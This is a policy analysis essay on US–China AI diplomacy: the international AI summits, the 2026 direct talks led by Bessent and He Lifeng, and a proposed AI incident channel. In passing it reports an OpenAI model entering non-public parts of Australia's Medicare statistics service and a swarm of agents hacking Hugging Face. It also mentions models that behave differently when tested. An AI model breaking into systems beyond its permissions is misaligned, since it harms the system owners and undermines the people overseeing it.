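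The evidence suggests that the meetings contributed little to the commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The United States had made that commitment on its own in 2022, and a State Department official publicly urged China to match it in early May 2024, before the Geneva talks. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its statement about Geneva or listed anyone from its defence ministry among the participants. A week after the talks, Harjani proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks.

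MacCarthy and Schonander describe the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI, so someone may have raised the subject there in private. Meeting in Geneva may also have helped officials prepare for the leaders' summit. But the United States had made its request before the Geneva talks, and the leaders settled the matter at their own summit. Peru provided the venue for that summit, but nobody credits it with the result.

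It is also unclear how much the two sides had to settle. In MacCarthy and Schonander's account, each already thought, for its own reasons, that keeping humans in charge was wise. The governments negotiated over when and where to say so, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as a good model for future understandings because it doesn't require trust or bargaining. Its weakness is that neither side can see inside the other's nuclear command systems to check whether it is keeping its word. Lima produced a joint statement on a very important subject, but no verified limit.

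### Paris, February 2025

In February 2025, France held the third summit in the series in Paris, with India as co-host. It called the meeting an AI *Action* Summit and gave safety much less attention. The declaration covered open and inclusive AI, ethics, and "making AI sustainable for people and the planet", according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, by the count in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

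The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for almost opposite reasons. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. Britain therefore wanted more of what the Bletchley summit had focused on. The Americans gave no reason at first, but they reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

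Vice President JD Vance had already made the American position fairly clear. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, he told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that policies for growth should come before safety. President Macron argued at the same summit that AI needed rules to move forward. Vance also warned foreign governments against stricter regulation of American technology companies. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* connects this warning to European and British laws on online content, and suggests that some in Washington may have read the declaration's call for inclusive AI as ideological bias.

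Signing was an easier choice for China. Its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said in Paris that China was willing to work with others on AI and share its achievements, according to eWeek, and little in the declaration conflicted with that. China gave up nothing by signing, and doing so made the United States look isolated.

A host that adds topics can attract more signatures, since more countries find something in the text that they care about, but it also gives each country more to object to. France collected twice as many signatories as Britain had but lost the United States, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. That may be a reasonable result for a summit about sharing the benefits of AI, but it is a poor one for a country that wants to bring the United States and China together, because other governments' signatures can't make up for the absence of either.

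France may not have had a better option, though. Vance objected to making safety a priority as well as to the language on inclusion, so a narrow text like Bletchley's might have failed too, although Britain would have been more likely to sign it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recommends a tighter focus on security risks, with individual states acting as bridges between the major powers. That approach doesn't require every country at a summit to agree on the same text.

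### Does the format still draw both powers?

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 suggests that a broad agenda doesn't always keep the United States from endorsing a declaration. India focused on spreading the benefits of AI and presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Both powers endorsed the declaration, though it was at least as broad as the Paris one. It was released late on a Saturday, a day later than most people expected (Fortune, 2026).

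The difference is probably due to how little the Indian text required. It contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It also stressed respect for national sovereignty (Vikaspedia), which suits both the American administration, given its dislike of foreign rules, and the Chinese government, which dislikes foreign criticism.

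France tried again on 9 November 2026 with nearly the opposite approach. Macron invited about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers to a meeting, held in Paris and by video, entirely about the risks of advanced models. Signatories of the resulting Paris Call promised to work on a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results. Developers also committed to having ways to shut down their models, including during training.

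The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine signatory companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Early press reports gave the totals as six countries and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta did not sign either, and no Chinese company is on the list.

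| Text | United States | China | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | 58 countries |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | 86 countries and two organisations, with a few more later |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 9 countries and 9 companies |

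Both powers signed the two texts that required nothing of them, and neither signed the one with the most detailed safety commitments. Five texts are a small sample, and the change of president in Washington explains some of the pattern. But the Paris Call demanded little. It sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. On incidents, the signatories agreed only to improve reporting and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Washington and Beijing had already agreed on their own AI incident channel, so they had little need of a French one. Ten days after the Paris meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA* (2026).

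The Paris Call did reach American developers without their government. If OpenAI and Anthropic test their models as they have promised and publish the results, Chinese researchers will be able to read them. That could be useful, but it would not be an agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in the series, the fifth, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, this time as a convener with its own agenda. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy and safe, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government expects to spend nearly six million francs and says that sponsors will have no influence (La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026)). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, told a UN meeting in Geneva in July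 2026 that he wants developing countries to have a full part in AI and wants its governance to work in practice (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)).

These plans resemble the New Delhi summit much more than the Paris Call. For that reason, they could well attract both the US and China, but they could also easily produce another declaration that changes nothing. The Swiss summit will also compete with the UN meeting that Rösti addressed, which was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings. The UN meeting's second session takes place in New York a month before the Swiss summit, and China has long preferred the UN for such work.

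Switzerland's choice of organiser is more promising for AI safety than its theme. Fabiola Gianotti ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to get scientists from many countries to work on the same technical problem. She will also have a series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, before the leaders arrive. A small meeting in that series on how to test models or classify incidents would give American and Chinese specialists a specific task, without needing eighty governments to approve the wording.

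## Do Washington and Beijing want a go-between?

For most of 2026, Washington and Beijing have managed without a go-between. They agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, held the first session in September and agreed on the AI incident channel a few days later. No third country played a visible part, but the talks have left much unsettled.

### How the direct talks began

Trump's government showed little interest in reviving AI safety talks with China after he returned to office in 2025, though many people had expected him to do so. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two governments' dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

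That changed in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that exposed serious flaws in software. Banks and other companies hurried to repair their networks, and officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). The US Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks on repairs, which probably helps explain why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came to lead the talks with China.

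During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Bessent said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump sounded less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard for two competitors to put them in place.

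Analysts told Reuters in July that China wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models (AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026)). Only the US government could answer those questions, and only Beijing could say what it would do about its own models, so the two had a reason to talk directly however good a mediator Singapore or Switzerland might be.

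### Trade officials took charge

The first session took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent led the American side, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy, led the Chinese side. Reuters had reported that this would be the first official US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Chinese account gave AI much less prominence. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers economic and trade talks and mentions only in its last sentence that the teams also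 discussed AI.

Putting the economic teams in charge avoids the mismatch between delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks. Bessent and He hold comparable positions, know each other and report to leaders who want a deal. But AI is now negotiated alongside tariffs, farm purchases and chip sales, so either side can hold up progress on safety to get something else. Economic officials are also an odd choice if, as one of Reuters' sources said, Beijing was hoping for technical discussions instead of political ones.

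Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). However, the Chinese announcement used "artificial intelligence" throughout (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). This difference is harmless, but it is a reason to expect that the two governments may describe the same agreement differently.

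### Two accounts of Shenzhen

A more serious difference followed the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

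China's published account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication on the security risks of AI and says that AI must always remain under human control. His remarks are compatible with what Bessent described, but they are much vaguer and do not specifically mention weapons.

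Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" at one point to "major" military actions or operations at others. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack. Until Beijing confirms a text, the Shenzhen agreement is weaker than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but which both presidents affirmed.

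It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held the separate November session that both governments had promised. Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for that session (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

### Did any third country help?

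The talks took place in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen, so neither side needed neutral ground. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where the United States is hosting the G20 summit of large economies. A multilateral meeting hosted by China also gave the leaders a reason to travel to Shenzhen, so neither occasion depends on a neutral host.

There is also no sign that another government carried messages or drafted terms. This isn't proof, since a discreet go-between might leave no public trace for years. But a go-between would have had little to do, because Bessent and He already met regularly about trade and the American side proposed the alert system itself.

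This fits China's past behaviour. In an interview in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an analyst named Zhao says that China prefers private, direct communication for serious messages and uses multilateral forums for publicity. When it has no direct channel, it often turns to third parties. For example, Pakistan carried messages between Beijing and the Nixon administration in the early 1970s, before the two had formal contacts. If Zhao is right, Beijing would be most open to a go-between if the direct talks collapsed, and is least open now.

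### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Under the AI incident channel, if a serious incident involves one country's models, its government should quickly alert the other, so that the other doesn't mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent described it in November as a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

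Neither government has said publicly which events count, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes found the same gaps in mid-November.

Two incidents in 2026 show why the threshold is hard to set. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither target was Chinese, so under a narrow definition Washington would have had nothing to report. But Beijing would surely want to know that a leading American company's agents had broken into other people's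 systems. A broad definition would require each government to report its own companies' embarrassing failures to its main rival, which neither is likely to accept.

The Australian case also shows a limit of any two-country arrangement. Australia was the country affected, but it would have learned nothing through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

Another gap is the lack of private-sector involvement, which Lim and Kok list among the plan's main weaknesses. The channel is of little use if developers don't tell their governments about accidents, and neither government has said what developers must report. In the United States, even early government access to new models is voluntary under a June executive order, which lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, according to Brookings.

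ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the Washington summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an AI-controlled drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, it's not obvious which of the two lines an official should use. Lawfare published a proposal that would avoid this confusion, through either a single AI hotline for civilian and military systems or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines.

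### Will anyone answer?

Even a well-defined channel works only if the other side answers. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, although the two governments had announced a secure phone link between their presidents a year earlier, according to War on the Rocks. They agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008, but China did not answer an American call on the crisis line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

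Silence of this kind would be particularly dangerous in an AI incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. If malicious code is spreading through Chinese power stations and nobody in Washington can explain it, Chinese commanders may soon assume it is an American attack.

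The main proposed remedy is routine use. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary line for technical information only, which officials would keep in working order through regular exchanges outside emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

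This seems sensible, because an official who talks to the same counterpart every month needs less political courage to answer an unexpected call. But it might not have helped in 1999 or 2023 if Chinese officials were waiting for their leaders to decide what to say. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, is more hopeful, because an alert system requires no strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He wants named contacts, a classification of incidents and an emergency procedure. The September announcement only promises a channel for now, and these additions would turn it into an agreed procedure, the fourth of the five kinds of result.

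### China wants a bigger room, and Washington does not

China supports international AI bodies, which might suggest that it would welcome a third country's help. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi launched in 2023, gives the United Nations the central role and calls for rules based on broad consensus instead of the preferences of a few countries. China also hosts its own meetings. Organisers of the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai planned for more than 1,400 guests and 140 forums, and 29 countries signed an agreement there to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed WAICO at the conference a year earlier, and its provisional headquarters are in Shanghai.

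At the UN, China can win support from developing countries that want access to AI, and in Shanghai it can also choose the guests. Neither forum serves as mediation, because neither puts a neutral party between China and the United States. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* shows that Chinese experts differ on how much other countries matter. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed club of technological powers, while scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, argue that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules.

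The Trump administration rejects global rules for AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. It sent a senior adviser to speak at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, but Brookings describes its participation as working-level.

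UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global system of AI governance at that meeting, and in November he called for a framework for managing the risks. The UN's own scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, so a framework that Washington refused to join would leave out most of that computing power.

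### The case against talking at all

Some American critics think AI talks with China are a mistake wherever they take place. They believe the United States must stay ahead, and they judge talks by whether the talks help China close the gap. The belief that America must stay ahead is common even among people who want more caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a safety slowdown in September but also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Bessent has said there would be no discussions if China were ahead.

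The first worry is that talks will give China time to catch up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent early in the year (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Most of that narrowing happened before the first session, so the talks can hardly have caused it, but they would still help China if they slowed the American response.

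A related worry is that American officials will soften export controls to keep the talks alive. Some evidence supports this. Reuters reported in July that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions. Washington had also cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chip by the May summit. But on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. The earlier restraint seems to have had more to do with the wider trade truce than with AI safety, and ending the AI dialogue probably wouldn't have removed the reasons for it.

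Critics also fear that talks will leak information, because a detailed conversation about how to test a model for hacking skills can reveal what the model can do. This fear is stronger because on 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. If the agencies are right, the government that American officials met less than two weeks later was tolerating the theft of the technology under discussion.

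Finally, China may make promises that nobody can check. This is the hawks' best argument against ambitious agreements, and it applies equally to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI and the Lima statement. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said "no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, citing the lack of data and the two sides' different views of the risks.

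Defenders of dialogue reply that information flows both ways. The questions Chinese officials ask can reveal which risks they take seriously and where they feel exposed. Beijing's interest in Mythos suggests that it fears American hacking tools. Reuters also reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's strongest models, which suggests that they worry about misuse too. Journalists reported both facts, but negotiators could ask for details that reporters can't get.

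The better reply is to keep the talks narrow. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes technical exchanges on how to confine a model during testing and how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and prefers joint or parallel exercises, shared terms and exchanges on evaluation. Lewis himself thinks standards and guidelines are more realistic than arms control.

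None of these proposals requires either country to limit its models or trust a promise it can't verify. Information could still leak, but officials can decide topic by topic what to withhold. The hawks' objections are therefore much stronger against a treaty than against an exchange about accidents.

### Objections to a go-between

Supporters of direct talks may still not want a third country involved. The proposal for a voluntary incident line recommends limiting it to the United States and China, because they lead in frontier AI and more participants would make coordination harder and bring their own political agendas. Secrecy is another reason, since an American official might tell Beijing about a flaw in an American model but hesitate to tell a third government with its own companies and intelligence services.

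Providing rooms in Geneva does not create global governance, so Kratsios's objection applies much less to a host than to a convener that gathers 80 countries to approve a text. The administration might therefore tolerate Switzerland hosting talks or Singapore holding a scientific meeting, but refuse to let either country write the agenda for official talks.

Some of the hawks' concerns are weaker when a third country runs a Track II meeting. Scientists meeting in Singapore have no chip controls to trade away, and their governments can ignore whatever they write. But these meetings lack authority. Chan stresses that official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject, and no private meeting can provide that approval.

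The direct talks still leave one opening for outsiders. Bessent said in May that the United States would build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". Cai says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. That disagreement could easily stall even routine work, such as agreeing on a list of reportable incidents. Both governments might find it easier to accept a neutral source's definition of a reportable incident than the other's, but a third country would need to have a good one ready before they asked.
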